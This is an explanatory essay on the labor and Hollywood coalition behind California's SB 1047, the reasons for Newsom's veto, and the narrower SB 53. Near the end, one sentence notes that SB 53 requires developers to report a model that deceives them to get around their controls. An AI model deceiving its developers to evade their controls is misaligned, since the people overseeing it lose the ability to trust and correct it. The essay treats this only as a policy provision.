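The Writers Guild, which also went on strike over AI in 2023, is not on any of the four committee and floor lists as a supporter or opponent of SB 1047. Neither are the Directors Guild, the stage and film crews' union IATSE, or the Teamsters, whose members include truck drivers on film sets. The sponsors did not name any of these unions in September, but they introduced their list of unions with "including", so it may not be complete.

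This silence does not imply opposition. SAG-AFTRA was missing from all four lists, then became the bill's most visible labor supporter within two weeks of the last one. If a union wrote to Newsom privately in September, the letter would not appear in the legislature's papers. Unions also have limited time for lobbying. IATSE and the Teamsters both had their own bills on the Federation's agenda that August, and SB 1047 would not have changed camera operators' or drivers' contracts.

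No unions were on the list of the bill's opponents, which had more than 150 names by the end of August, mostly technology start-ups and business associations.

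## Why did actors and unions back a bill about catastrophes?

Some people who worry about "AI power" mean the power of the systems, since a future model might help somebody build a biological weapon or shut down an electric grid. Others mean the power of the companies that own the systems and decide what to build, when to release it and what to charge. A scientist might fear the models without objecting to the companies that make them, while a union organizer might think talk of catastrophe is hype and still want the state to have some authority over Google.

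SB 1047 could appeal both to people worried about catastrophes and to people worried about corporate power, because it tried to make dangerous systems safer by putting legal duties on a handful of companies. One of its sponsors, Economic Security California Action, made both arguments. Ari Kagan testified for the group at an Assembly hearing on 18 June 2024 about AI that could wipe out California's electric grid or cause another pandemic (CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2024). Two months later, the group's director, Teri Olle, told Lovely (2024, *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry*) that the bill raised the question "Who decides?" and that the people making these choices for everyone else were so few that they could "fit in a minivan".

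Supporters' own words, the other bills they backed, and when they joined are therefore better evidence of their motives than a signature on a letter, which reveals little about why someone signed.

### Belief in catastrophic risk

SAG-AFTRA's leaders and the other signers of the artists' letter acted as people who feared catastrophe itself would. They named the harms the bill covers, pointed to the scientists who warn of them, and kept campaigning once their own interests were safe, publishing the letter a week after Newsom signed the two replica laws.

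Still, copying a bill's examples into a letter doesn't show much conviction, and the sponsors were handing out talking points. Jason George's remark about *Oppenheimer* is better evidence, because it sounds like his own. He compared Geoffrey Hinton to the physicist in the film, an inventor who comes to fear his invention, in a story where the companies play no part. Hinton's case for SB 1047, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee quoted in April, was also about the technology. He wrote that forty years earlier nobody, himself included, had foreseen how far AI would progress, and that the risks now called for a law "with real teeth".

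Adam Conover backed the bill even though he dismissed the robot uprising as "fluff". *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story* quotes Dean Ball, a policy writer who had criticized the bill, as writing that the actors knew little about catastrophic risk, that some of them even dismissed the possibility, and that they liked anything that "hurts AI". Ball seems to have had people like Conover in mind. Scott Alexander, who supported the bill, was almost as skeptical of SAG-AFTRA's own letter. To him it sounded like the work of a union that would support basically any bill against AI, though he thought the later artists' letter showed a more specific interest in existential risk.

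Ball was partly right about Conover, who joked about the uprising but said in the same sentence that the industry's billionaires were causing "real risks". Among the bill's backers in Sacramento, Wiener, Olle and Encode Justice founder Sneha Revanur all told Lovely that they were far more focused on catastrophes than on human extinction. The bill would have counted a large enough cyberattack on infrastructure as a critical harm, and people can expect such an attack without believing in hostile machines.

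SAG-AFTRA's record does not fit the charge that it would back anything against AI. California passed more than 40 AI bills in 2024, on subjects from self-driving trucks to election misinformation, according to Lovely, but most of the AI bills that SAG-AFTRA tracked concerned its members' own trade.

There is almost no evidence of the other unions' reasons. At the June hearing, SEIU's Kimberly Rosenberger spoke one sentence, giving her name, union and position. She spoke during the opponents' turn, explaining that she was "trying to be in two places at once". The committee let only the main witnesses give reasons, so her not mentioning catastrophe means little.

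### Distrust of the companies

Supporters who mainly objected to corporate power would have talked more about who owns AI than about weapons, and they would probably have fought the same companies on other issues. Many of the artists did talk that way. Adam McKay complained about "massive for-profit tech companies", Mark Ruffalo and Conover complained about billionaires, and Joely Fisher wanted guardrails on "Big Tech".

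Women's groups also wrote to Newsom in support of SB 1047 at the same time as SAG-AFTRA. Christian Nunes, president of the National Organization for Women, told The Verge that she saw the bill as part of a broader project to hold Big Tech accountable. Valerie McGinty, founder of the political committee Fund Her, contrasted the experts who had warned about AI with "Big Tech executives skimping on AI safety".

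SAG-AFTRA had also taken on the technology companies that summer by backing one of the proposals to fund local journalism with a tax on platforms such as Google and Meta, which Newsom helped defeat in August by arranging a deal with Google instead. The union's support was partly self-interested, since it represents broadcasters. Lovely also saw a political rift, as several prominent technology billionaires had moved to the right while Hollywood's biggest stars had endorsed Kamala Harris for president.

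But dislike of rich technologists does not fully explain why these people supported a bill that Elon Musk also backed. George said he was not afraid of AI, and Joseph Gordon-Levitt wanted it to advance as fast as it safely could. SAG-AFTRA was also less combative than its famous members. In the lines of its letter that The Verge quoted, the union wrote about dangers, injuries to its members and the duty of policymakers, but did not criticize the companies.

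Supporters often both feared the AI systems and distrusted their owners. McKay objected that companies were deploying advanced AI with very little oversight, which would hardly matter if advanced AI were harmless. Distrust explains the tone of the artists' campaign better than fear does, but it doesn't explain why they chose this bill over the many others aimed at technology companies.

### What the bill offered labor

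SB 1047 came from an alliance between people worried about AI systems and people worried about AI companies. According to *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, which relies on anonymous supporters, Economic Security California Action came up with CalCompute, the public computing cluster, and "some kind of deal" combined its wish list with that of the AI safety groups.

The group told the California Senate Judiciary Committee that AI was among the most concentrated markets in America, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft controlled access to both cloud computing and large models. It said these companies also owned businesses elsewhere in the supply chain, so they could offer some competitors better prices or deals than others, which put start-ups they did not own at a disadvantage.

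The spring version of the bill contained two remedies. The first would have required cloud companies, and developers selling access to covered models, to publish uniform prices. It would also have barred them from unlawful discrimination and anticompetitive conduct in setting prices or granting access, though cloud companies could still have given discounts to public bodies, universities and noncommercial researchers. The second, CalCompute, would have given researchers and small companies an alternative to the cloud companies. To show why they might need it, the committee's staff quoted Washington Post figures. Meta aimed to acquire 350,000 specialized AI chips, while Stanford's Natural Language Processing Group had 68. In 2022, industry produced 32 significant machine learning models and academics three.

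At the June hearing, Wiener called pricing transparency one of the "pro-consumer, pro-competition aspects" of his bill. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group that opposed the bill, praised CalCompute but told the Senate committee that the bill's special treatment of models built on existing ones would entrench the largest developers. That argument became harder to make after Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill.

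This did little for union members directly, since actors and ironworkers do not rent computing clusters. But unions might have liked the principle that the state can set terms for dominant companies and provide a public alternative. Whistleblower protection was more familiar to them, because it limits what an employer can do to a worker who speaks up.

The legislature treated the three provisions very differently:

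| Provision | Spring 2024 | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Fair pricing | Uniform public prices; no unlawful discrimination in price or access | Deleted |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees could tell the attorney general about violations | Employees could also go to the Labor Commissioner, and could report dangerous models that the rest of the bill did not cover |
| CalCompute | The state technology department would create it, advised by consultants from laboratories, universities and the private sector | A consortium of 14, open to union representatives, would plan it if the legislature provided money |

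Anthropic (2024), the San Francisco developer of the Claude models, had asked for some of these changes in a letter of 23 July. It asked the legislature to delete the pricing section as "unrelated to the primary goal of preventing catastrophic risks". It also objected to "labor law provisions" that it considered unnecessary for safety, and to whistleblower rules that covered contractors, which it said could include "anything from data labelers to food vendors". The California Legislature's final text omits the pricing section, and its numbering jumps from section 22604 to 22606.

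Anthropic did not get the changes it wanted to the bill's whistleblower protections. Wiener had promised the Assembly's privacy committee in June that he would expand the protections, and the final text still covered contractors. Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom on 21 August that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but it still considered the whistleblower section too broad and open to abuse.

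The bill's provisions for CalCompute became friendlier to labor between June and August. The final text opened the consortium to union representatives and required it to follow labor standards and recommend ways for CalCompute to prioritize the state's existing public workforce. SEIU, which has many members in public services, had the most obvious interest in that last requirement.

The dates make it unlikely that these provisions won the unions' support. The Iron Workers supported the bill by April and SEIU by 18 June, when the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's description of CalCompute's planners still didn't mention unions. SAG-AFTRA joined in September, after the pricing section was removed. A union may have asked for the later additions, but nobody has said so, and no union is known to have cited any of the three as a reason for its support.

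Economic Security California Action continued to make the argument after 2024. When Newsom vetoed the bill, Olle blamed the influence of the "deep pocketed tech industry" in the group's statement, *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support for Accountability* (2024). A commentary in CalMatters (2025) likened public computing to the Postal Service and argued that it would be free of pressure to put profit first. SB 53 later revived CalCompute, which the Economic Security Project welcomed as a public option in a market that three companies dominated.

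When Economic Security California Action made its case to the Senate committee for SB 1047's pricing rules, it talked about start-ups. It later linked market power to labor as well. Its *Building a Tech Economy That Works for All Californians* (2026) calls for stronger antitrust enforcement, public technology infrastructure, and protections for workers whose pay and jobs depend on algorithms they cannot see or contest.

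### The lesson of 2023

George explained his union's activism by calling performers "the canaries in the coal mine". On this account, actors learned from the 2023 strike, in which they won rules on digital replicas, how quickly AI could change a trade, and they wanted safeguards in place before it changed everything else. If this is right, workers affected by AI early should have been more active than others and should have drawn on their own experience.

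SAG-AFTRA told Newsom about deepfake pornography and stolen likenesses, and it campaigned more visibly than any other union. By then OpenAI, which opposed the bill, had faced accusations that it copied Scarlett Johansson's voice for ChatGPT.

Early experience of AI was neither necessary nor sufficient for support, though. The Writers Guild had struck over AI for even longer than the actors, but it took no known position on SB 1047. The first union to support the bill was the Iron Workers, a construction union.

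The reasoning also has a gap. Actors whose faces have been copied without permission learn about consent and how slowly the law reacts, but nothing about whether a model can help make a biological weapon. Their experience does support acting early, which other supporters argued for using different examples. McGinty told The Verge that social media had done children harm that was hard to reverse, and that she did not want to be "stuck playing catch up again". In June, when Assemblymember Jacqui Irwin asked Wiener what harm there would be in waiting, he cited social media and data privacy.

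The strike is therefore a good explanation of why SAG-AFTRA paid attention to AI law and why it preferred binding terms to voluntary promises. It does not explain why other unions backed the bill, or show that performers had any special insight into catastrophic risk.

### A precedent for later laws

A union might also support SB 1047, whatever it covered, because it would be the first binding law of its kind. A legislature that had imposed duties on AI developers once might do so again to benefit workers or artists. The Verge thought this precedent was a likely reason that SAG-AFTRA and the women's groups supported the bill and that the industry fiercely opposed it.

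SAG-AFTRA's description of the bill as "a measured first step" fits this explanation. The union was also backing legislation on likenesses at the time, and The Verge noted that the NO FAKES Act, a federal bill against deepfakes, was still pending. Some of the clearest evidence that the bill might lead to something broader comes from Anthropic, which did not want that. In July it warned about the new powers the bill would give the attorney general and the Labor Commissioner. In August it urged the state not to "commandeer" the law for unrelated goals if Newsom signed it.

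The supporters who talked openly about precedent hoped that other places would copy California's rules on dangerous models. Nunes wrote to Newsom that California's AI safety standards would "change the world". Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, told The Verge that this could be Newsom's "Pat Brown moment", a reference to the governor who signed a pioneering law on car exhaust in 1966. No actor or union is known to have said that SB 1047 would make it easier to pass laws on work or likeness.

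SB 1047 would have been an awkward model for laws on digital replicas or workplace automation. Its duties depended on very large amounts of computing power and on harms such as mass casualties. Those criteria don't help decide when a studio may clone a voice or a grocery chain may automate a checkout. The artists also had a much closer precedent when they published their letter, because California had just enacted two binding laws on digital replicas. A victory over the technology lobby would have encouraged labor, and experienced union officials presumably knew that, but this is a guess about their thinking.

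### Favors between allies

Advocacy groups often support each other's bills, and the AI safety groups have backed some of labor's bills. If the unions endorsed SB 1047 as part of a trade, one would expect to find a labor clause in the bill, help for the unions' own bills at about the same time, or a participant who remembered such an understanding.

The only deal anyone has described is the one between the bill's sponsors. Ball wrote that Encode Justice had "recruited" members of SAG-AFTRA, which suggests persuasion rather than an exchange. He and Rob Wiblin, a host of the *80,000 Hours* podcast, which has ties to effective altruism, both treated a bargain as a future possibility. After the veto, Wiblin asked whether people worried about existential risk from AI should join a "popular front" for a single large bill that also addressed the concerns of unions and actors, and Ball urged them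 not to. Wiblin would have had little reason to ask if SB 1047 had already been that bill.

The timing does not suggest that SAG-AFTRA was returning a favor. When it wrote to Newsom in early September, he had not yet signed its two replica bills, and a cautious lobbyist might have avoided asking him to sign a third bill that most of the AI industry opposed. By the time the union's leaders signed the artists' letter, both replica bills were law, so it no longer needed help with them.

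SEIU and the Iron Workers quite possibly backed the bill as a courtesy between allied groups. Taking a position took little effort, they gave no reasons, and Wiener may simply have asked for their support. The motives of UFCW and the California Federation of Labor Unions are even harder to judge.

These differences bear on the suspicion that the whole coalition was formed for convenience. The Verge reported on 11 September that SAG-AFTRA and the women's groups seemed to see "strategic value" in joining it. Thirteen days later, Lovely judged that the actors' union was motivated by much more than convenience. Lovely was not neutral, having described the fight in August as one between "AI's capitalists", defending their interests, and a coalition of civil society groups, workers and the wider public. His view of SAG-AFTRA is still the more convincing one, because its leaders signed a second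 appeal in their own names for a bill that would not have changed any performer's contract. His judgment does not extend to the other four labor organizations, and convenience would explain everything they are known to have done.

### The complaint that the bill ignored present harms

Some critics objected that SB 1047 dealt with disasters that might never come while AI was already hurting people. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote that the bill "seems heavily skewed toward addressing hypothetical existential risks". On 19 August, after the bill had been amended, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) told the speaker of the Assembly that substantial problems remained with its "underlying construct". In September, Newsom similarly asked which risks were "demonstrable" and which were "hypothetical", and said he could not solve for everything.

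The complaint was largely fair as a description of the bill. SB 1047 would have given no remedy to an illustrator whose pictures a company had used to train a model, or to a call-center worker whom a chatbot had replaced. Wiener acknowledged in his April statement to the California Senate Judiciary Committee that the bill would "not address all of AI's risks and harms", but he called it a necessary step.

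Kagan defended the bill's narrow focus at the June hearing. He said it covered only the largest risks to society, which current models did not pose but the next generation might, and that he did not want to wait for an "AI Chernobyl". His reply explains why legislators might act before the harm occurs, but not why they should focus on it rather than on lost jobs.

The artists had a more practical answer, that Newsom could do both. They thanked him for the replica laws and then asked him to sign SB 1047. The legislature passed dozens of bills on existing uses of AI in 2024 along with SB 1047, so there is little sign that it crowded the others out. TechEquity, an advocacy group whose AI principles are about access to jobs, housing and health care, supported SB 1047 in July.

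Two socialist magazines questioned whether people had to choose between addressing immediate harms and speculative ones. *Jacobin*, in a passage that *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story* quotes, conceded that there were trade-offs but argued that the same companies were behind both kinds of harm, and described the conflict as "capitalism versus humanity". Nathan Robinson, the editor of *Current Affairs*, had once shared the critics' view that known problems should come before speculative disasters. He wrote that using the new systems had changed his mind about how powerful they were, and that institutions beyond the public's control were putting everyone at risk.

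Alexander thought the two camps had been moving closer together. People who had worried for years about runaway superintelligence were now also concerned with terrorism and inequality, while some on the left had begun to take AI's capabilities seriously. He suspected they had stayed apart because of an old accusation that talk of doom was a sneaky way to advertise AI. He argued that SB 1047 had weakened this accusation, because the people warning of doom had now fought some of the industry's largest companies.

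## Did Hollywood's support influence Governor Newsom?

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 five days after the artists published their letter. Several signers had helped him stay in office, but so had some of the bill's opponents.

### Newsom's friends in both industries

The signers of the artists' letter told Newsom "We voted for you", and some had also supported him in other ways. Mark Hamill, Alyssa Milano, Shonda Rhimes and J.J. Abrams backed him in the 2021 recall election, which he survived, Lovely reported. Mark Ruffalo did too, according to the Los Angeles Times. Abrams also gave $32,400 to Newsom's 2022 campaign. Jane Fonda had fought oil drilling alongside the governor, and he inducted Ava DuVernay into the California Hall of Fame in 2022.

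Lovely thought the decision might come down to "raw power politics", with Newsom choosing between technology and entertainment, California's two best-known industries. But technology executives had done at least as much for him as Hollywood had. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024), more than half a dozen of them each gave over $100,000 to his campaign against the recall, including Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and the San Francisco investor Ron Conway. The newspaper also counted Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, among the technology donors, so the two industries overlapped. Google's founders were on the guest list for Newsom's 2008 wedding, and Marc Benioff, the chief executive of the software company Salesforce, is his oldest child's godfather.

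Some of these people worked against SB 1047. Conway was one of several wealthy investors who fought it, according to *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* (2024). The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz hired Jason Kinney, a lobbyist and Newsom confidant, according to Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires*. The artists therefore had no special claim on the governor's loyalty, though this does not prove that donors or friends decided the matter.

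Newsom had also long disliked regulation he considered pointless. His interest in government came partly from his irritation at a San Francisco rule that made him install a mop sink in his carpeted wine shop. Lorena Gonzalez, who led the California Federation of Labor Unions, told the Los Angeles Times, "His favorite word is 'innovation.'" But he sometimes acted against technology companies' wishes. In 2024 he signed a law limiting "addictive feeds" for minors over the opposition of the Chamber of Progress, whose members included Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta.

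### Newsom's doubts in September

On 17 September Newsom appeared before both Hollywood and the tech industry. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Newsom signs bills offering AI protections for actors* (2024), he signed the two replica laws at SAG-AFTRA's headquarters in Los Angeles, where the union's chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, said Newsom had "led the way in protecting people" from replication without their consent. In San Francisco he spoke with Benioff on stage at Dreamforce, Salesforce's annual conference.

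Newsom watched two leaders in the field argue backstage about SB 1047. One told him "absolutely" to sign it, and the other said "absolutely not". He told the Los Angeles Times (2024) that day that he had not made up his mind. He said it was the kind of bill where "it depends on who the last person was on the call".

Newsom sounded less open on stage. *California Governor's desk overflows with AI bills* (Lazzaro, 2024) quotes him as wanting regulation that "supports risk-taking, but not recklessness", but worrying about the bill's "outsized impact" and its "chilling effect, particularly in the open source community". He said he wanted California to keep dominating AI, but also spoke of a "deep sense of responsibility" to address some of the "more extreme concerns" about the technology. Lovely thought he was leaning toward a veto. Wiener was more hopeful, telling reporters that the governor's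 public statements about innovation and regulation "align with SB 1047".

Newsom's remark about the last caller gave both sides a reason to keep trying to persuade him. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action counted more than 4,000 people who called his office in September to ask him to sign the bill. Newsom may not have meant the remark literally. If he did, it favored people who could reach him personally, as many of the bill's opponents could. No signer of the artists' letter is known to have spoken to him about SB 1047.

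The veto disappointed the artists who had trusted Newsom to sign SB 1047. Others had suspected that the ceremony at SAG-AFTRA's headquarters was "intentional misdirection", as Lovely's source put it, but the veto did not prove them right. Newsom had good reason to sign the replica laws anyway, since a major union had sponsored both. If the ceremony was meant as a distraction, it also failed. Two days later, Lazzaro called the replica laws a win for SAG-AFTRA but described SB 1047 as "the most significant bill of them all" and said its fate was undecided.

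Newsom used the replica laws to soften the veto. On 29 September, his office published *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024), which lists both laws among the AI bills he had signed in the previous 30 days and presents those bills as the most comprehensive package in the country.

### The campaign for a veto

The Chamber of Progress released an AI-generated rock song about the bill, with the lyric "veto the chains that hold us down". Its page *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* collected criticism from researchers and company founders, including Jeremy Howard of Answer.AI, who said the bill risked "hindering the state's leadership in this crucial field". A coalition letter that the R Street Institute published as *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* warned of "stagnation" if California followed Europe's approach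 to technology.

Facebook and Google together spent nearly $800,000 lobbying California's government in the first half of 2024. That sum covered dozens of other policies as well as SB 1047, so it doesn't measure what they spent on this bill.

The bill's opponents disagreed with the artists mainly about whether the danger was real. In a letter to Newsom, technology groups called the harms the bill aimed to prevent "theoretical" but said the damage to California's economy would be "all too real". Greenhut, who works for the R Street Institute, quoted the letter in *Newsom Intelligently Wields Veto Pen*. The article also quotes Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, who contrasted the actual risks of AI with "an army of robots with red laser eyes".

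Few opponents seem to have attacked the celebrities for lacking technical training, though it was an easy criticism to make. Dean Ball came closest when he remarked on how little the actors knew about catastrophic risk. Greenhut made the same complaint about legislators and regulators. He quoted Assemblymember Jim Wood, who had admitted that he knew "very little" about AI but would rather do something wrong than have nobody do anything.

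The artists answered that they were passing on other people's expertise. Their letter had cited the AI companies' own employees, and Ruffalo and Gordon-Levitt later told readers, "Don't take our word for it." That answer is partly fair, since people regularly act on expert warnings they could not have worked out themselves. But the experts disagreed about the bill, and the artists could not tell the governor which experts were right.

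Thad Kousser, a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, told KQED for *California Blinks* that many people in Sacramento could not predict how the bill would affect the AI industry. Hearing so many people in the industry call it dangerous, he said, they may have decided that "the safer step is just vetoing". If this was true of Newsom, the artists could show him that famous people and ordinary voters were worried, but they could not resolve his doubts about what the bill would do to AI companies.

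### The veto message

If Newsom had done nothing by 30 September, SB 1047 would have become law without his signature. He sent it back to the Senate a day before the deadline. Newsom (2024), in his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, made four main objections:

- The bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, though smaller, specialized ones might prove just as dangerous. It could therefore give the public "a false sense of security".
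- It took no account of whether an AI system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system.
- It did not rest on an "empirical trajectory analysis", meaning evidence about how AI systems and their abilities were developing.
- It might curtail innovation that served the public.

Newsom did not mention the artists, the unions or the polls, but he agreed with the bill's supporters that AI needed safety rules. He wrote that California could not "wait for a major catastrophe" before acting, that developers must adopt safety protocols, and that the state might well have to act without Congress. He accepted SAG-AFTRA's argument that policymakers had a responsibility to step in, but rejected SB 1047 as the way to do it.

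Newsom's warning about false security was the closest he came to answering SAG-AFTRA, which had called the bill "a measured first step". He was in effect replying that a badly chosen first step could persuade people that the state had the problem under control. He had no comparable answer to the artists' main evidence, a warning from AI company employees about the most powerful models. The possibility that smaller models are also dangerous is a reason to regulate them as well as the largest ones.

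His second objection also fit the bill poorly. The bill did not restrict functions, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*. It required developers to check that a model was safe to release, regardless of how customers then used it.

Many of the bill's supporters did not believe that Newsom had given his real reasons. Mowshowitz noted that in mid-September the governor had worried about a chilling effect on small developers, but later complained that the bill left out small models. He thought Newsom would have been even more likely to veto a broader bill. He also quoted the journalist Kelsey Piper, who asked whether anyone in California believed the explanation. Mowshowitz found only one person, Ball, who took even part of it at face value.

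The two complaints are easier to reconcile than Mowshowitz allowed. A rule for the largest models could miss a dangerous specialized model and also discourage companies such as Meta from releasing their largest models openly, which would hurt small developers who build on them. But if Newsom wanted wider coverage, he had months to ask for it. Wiener told KQED that the governor's office did not engage with his office while the bill was in the legislature. By the time SAG-AFTRA and the artists voiced their support, Newsom could only accept or reject the bill as it stood.

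### Reactions to the veto

In the statement *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener complained that the governor had faulted the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far. He called it "patently absurd" to imply that the bill had no empirical basis. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund called the veto a "dangerous gamble with the public's safety", and Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice said the group would keep fighting. Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action blamed the technology industry's money.

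SAG-AFTRA was milder toward Newsom, who had signed the union's own two bills twelve days before. In the lines the Los Angeles Times quoted, a union spokesperson did not criticize him. The spokesperson said that people were already experiencing the dangers of AI, and that regulation was urgent "to avoid inevitable catastrophes that come with unchecked tech". "Inevitable" was a stronger word about catastrophe than any the union had used in the published parts of its September letter.

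In Time, Ruffalo and Gordon-Levitt told readers to "follow the money," pointing to the lobbyists hired by technology companies and investors. They accused Newsom of claiming that the harms were not based in "science and fact". This was unfair. Newsom had used those words to praise the work of government experts, and he objected that the bill lacked an empirical basis, not that the harms were imaginary. Their argument that he rejected waiting in principle but then chose to wait was stronger.

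The two actors promised to "fight in greater numbers" next time. In October 2025, Gordon-Levitt called the governor "too scared" to sign a different AI bill, one meant to protect children, according to TheWrap's *Joseph Gordon-Levitt Slams Gavin Newsom as 'Too Scared'*.

### How much difference the artists made

Hollywood's support was not enough to prevent the veto, but it may still have had some effect. Outside accounts give it little weight. Jacobin's *With Newsom's Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* (2024) attributed the veto to a pressure campaign by the technology industry, while Transformer attributed it to donors and Newsom's presidential ambitions. Greenhut thought the veto was simply good policy. An opponent's celebratory letter, *A victory for innovation and open source*, credited investors, company founders and researchers with defeating the bill.

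Stronger backing from labor might not have changed the result either. On 28 September, the day before the SB 1047 veto, Newsom's office released his veto of the Teamsters' bill on driverless trucks, one of nine bills on the California Federation of Labor Unions' August agenda. He had rejected a similar bill in 2023. He did sign the replica laws, but they required much less of AI developers than SB 1047 would have.

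The clearest effect of Hollywood's support was on press coverage. The artists' letter prompted stories in the Los Angeles Times, The Verge, the entertainment trade publication Deadline and the Daily Dot, and reporters mentioned it again when they covered the veto. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) quoted from it, and SiliconANGLE (2024) named Hollywood actors among the groups that had lobbied Newsom intensely. This coverage brought an argument about frontier models to readers who might not otherwise have seen it. Fortune (2024) described the letter as building on SAG-AFTRA's lobbying against AI copies of its members' work, although the signers had insisted that this bill was not about artists.

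Publicity could have influenced Newsom by making a veto more awkward. He said at Dreamforce that SB 1047 had "created its own weather system" of public debate, and he wrote in his veto message that it had "magnified the conversation" about AI's dangers. But the Dreamforce remark came a week before the artists' letter. SAG-AFTRA had endorsed the bill by then, but so had many other prominent supporters.

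It is harder to say whether the artists helped bring about Newsom's promise to return to the subject. When he vetoed the bill, he announced that three experts would help the state develop rules for AI and said he would work with the legislature in its next session. The Los Angeles Times suggested that he was "perhaps anticipating criticism". If so, the artists probably contributed, since disappointing film stars as well as researchers would bring him more criticism. But he had ordered state agencies in September 2023 to study threats to infrastructure, and he had spoken at Dreamforce of his responsibility to address extreme risks, so he might have made the same promise without Hollywood's involvement.

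The three experts were Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist; Jennifer Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. None of them came from Hollywood or a union. Newsom's office promised labor a separate discussion, with academics and businesses, about how to use AI in the workplace.

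## Did the same actors and unions support SB 53?

Three of the five labor organizations that endorsed SB 1047 also supported SB 53: the California Federation of Labor Unions, SEIU California and the Iron Workers. Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower bill, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. There is no public record of SAG-AFTRA or UFCW supporting SB 53, and Hollywood's artists do not appear to have written to the governor again.

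### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 started out much smaller than SB 1047. When the California Senate Judiciary Committee (2025) heard it on 8 April, it contained only whistleblower protections and CalCompute, the public computing cluster. The committee received no timely letters of opposition, and the full Senate passed the bill by 37 to 0 on 28 May. On 17 June, the three experts Newsom had asked for advice after the veto published their report. They called for developers to disclose how they manage risks and to report serious incidents, though they endorsed no particular bill. By mid-July Wiener had added both requirements to SB 53.

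The final text covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in SB 1047. Most of the duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a "frontier AI framework" that explains how they measure and reduce catastrophic risk, protect model weights from theft and would respond to an emergency. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new model, and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Smaller companies that train frontier models have to publish only basic facts, such as a model's release date and intended uses. All covered developers must report serious incidents.

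SB 1047 would have set a legal standard for developers' safeguards and barred the riskiest releases. SB 53 leaves those decisions to the company, which must publish its precautions and follow them. The law sets no minimum standard for them, so a company could comply by making modest promises and keeping them. Staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) called this "a very light-touch approach".

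| | SB 1047, as passed in 2024 | SB 53, as signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Those using more than 10^26 operations, at a cost above $100 million | Those using more than 10^26 operations; main duties only above $500 million in annual revenue |
| Scale of harm | Mass casualties, or $500 million of damage | Death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident |
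| Safeguards | Reasonable care, a shutdown capability, no release at unreasonable risk | Whatever the company's published framework promises |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury |
| Largest penalties | 10 percent of the model's computing cost, then 30 percent | $1 million per violation |
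| Protected whistleblowers | Employees, contractors, officers and some unpaid advisers | Employees whose job is to deal with the risk of critical safety incidents |

A $1 million fine is at most 0.2 percent of the annual revenue of any company that SB 53's main duties cover. The bill also gives the state and victims no new claim for damages if a model causes a catastrophe. Senator Scott Wiener's office said in *What They Are Saying* that the bill "does not impose any new liability for harms caused by AI systems". Under SB 1047, the attorney general could have sued for damages when a developer's violation led to harm.

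The duty to report incidents is narrower too. SB 1047 would have required developers to report the theft of a model's weights, but SB 53 requires this only if the theft results in death or injury. But SB 53 does require companies to report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. Wiener's office called that requirement the first of its kind in the world.

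### What the late amendments took from workers

The legislature weakened SB 53 between 2 and 5 September, days before the final votes. It dropped the independent audits that would have begun in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and removed contractors from the whistleblower section. According to the Assembly committee's staff, the legislature made these changes to address opponents' concerns.

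The San Francisco Public Press, a nonprofit news organization, compared the drafts. Early versions protected any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer. The final version protects only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". That leaves out most employees, as well as freelancers and temporary workers. The Assembly committee's staff pointed out that it also leaves out auditors and red-teamers, the outside specialists who test a model by trying to make it misbehave.

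This matters to labor because contractors often outnumber employees in the AI industry, as the Public Press reported. A company can end a contract more easily than it can fire an employee, so contractors have more reason to keep quiet about a danger. When protection depends on a worker's status or job description, the employer also has some control over who is protected. SB 1047 would have covered contractors, as the federal whistleblower laws for aviation, cars and railroads do.

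California's general whistleblower law still protects employees outside the safety teams if they report lawbreaking, but not if they warn of a danger that breaks no law. Many dangers may be legal in a lightly regulated industry, which is why the experts Newsom appointed had suggested protecting a wider range of reports.

SB 53 does protect some people who speak up before harm occurs, although the Public Press concluded that it does not. An employee in a covered job is protected if he or she has reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, and does not have to prove that the disaster will happen. But the risk must be catastrophic, so an employee who foresaw an accident that might kill ten people could not rely on this provision.

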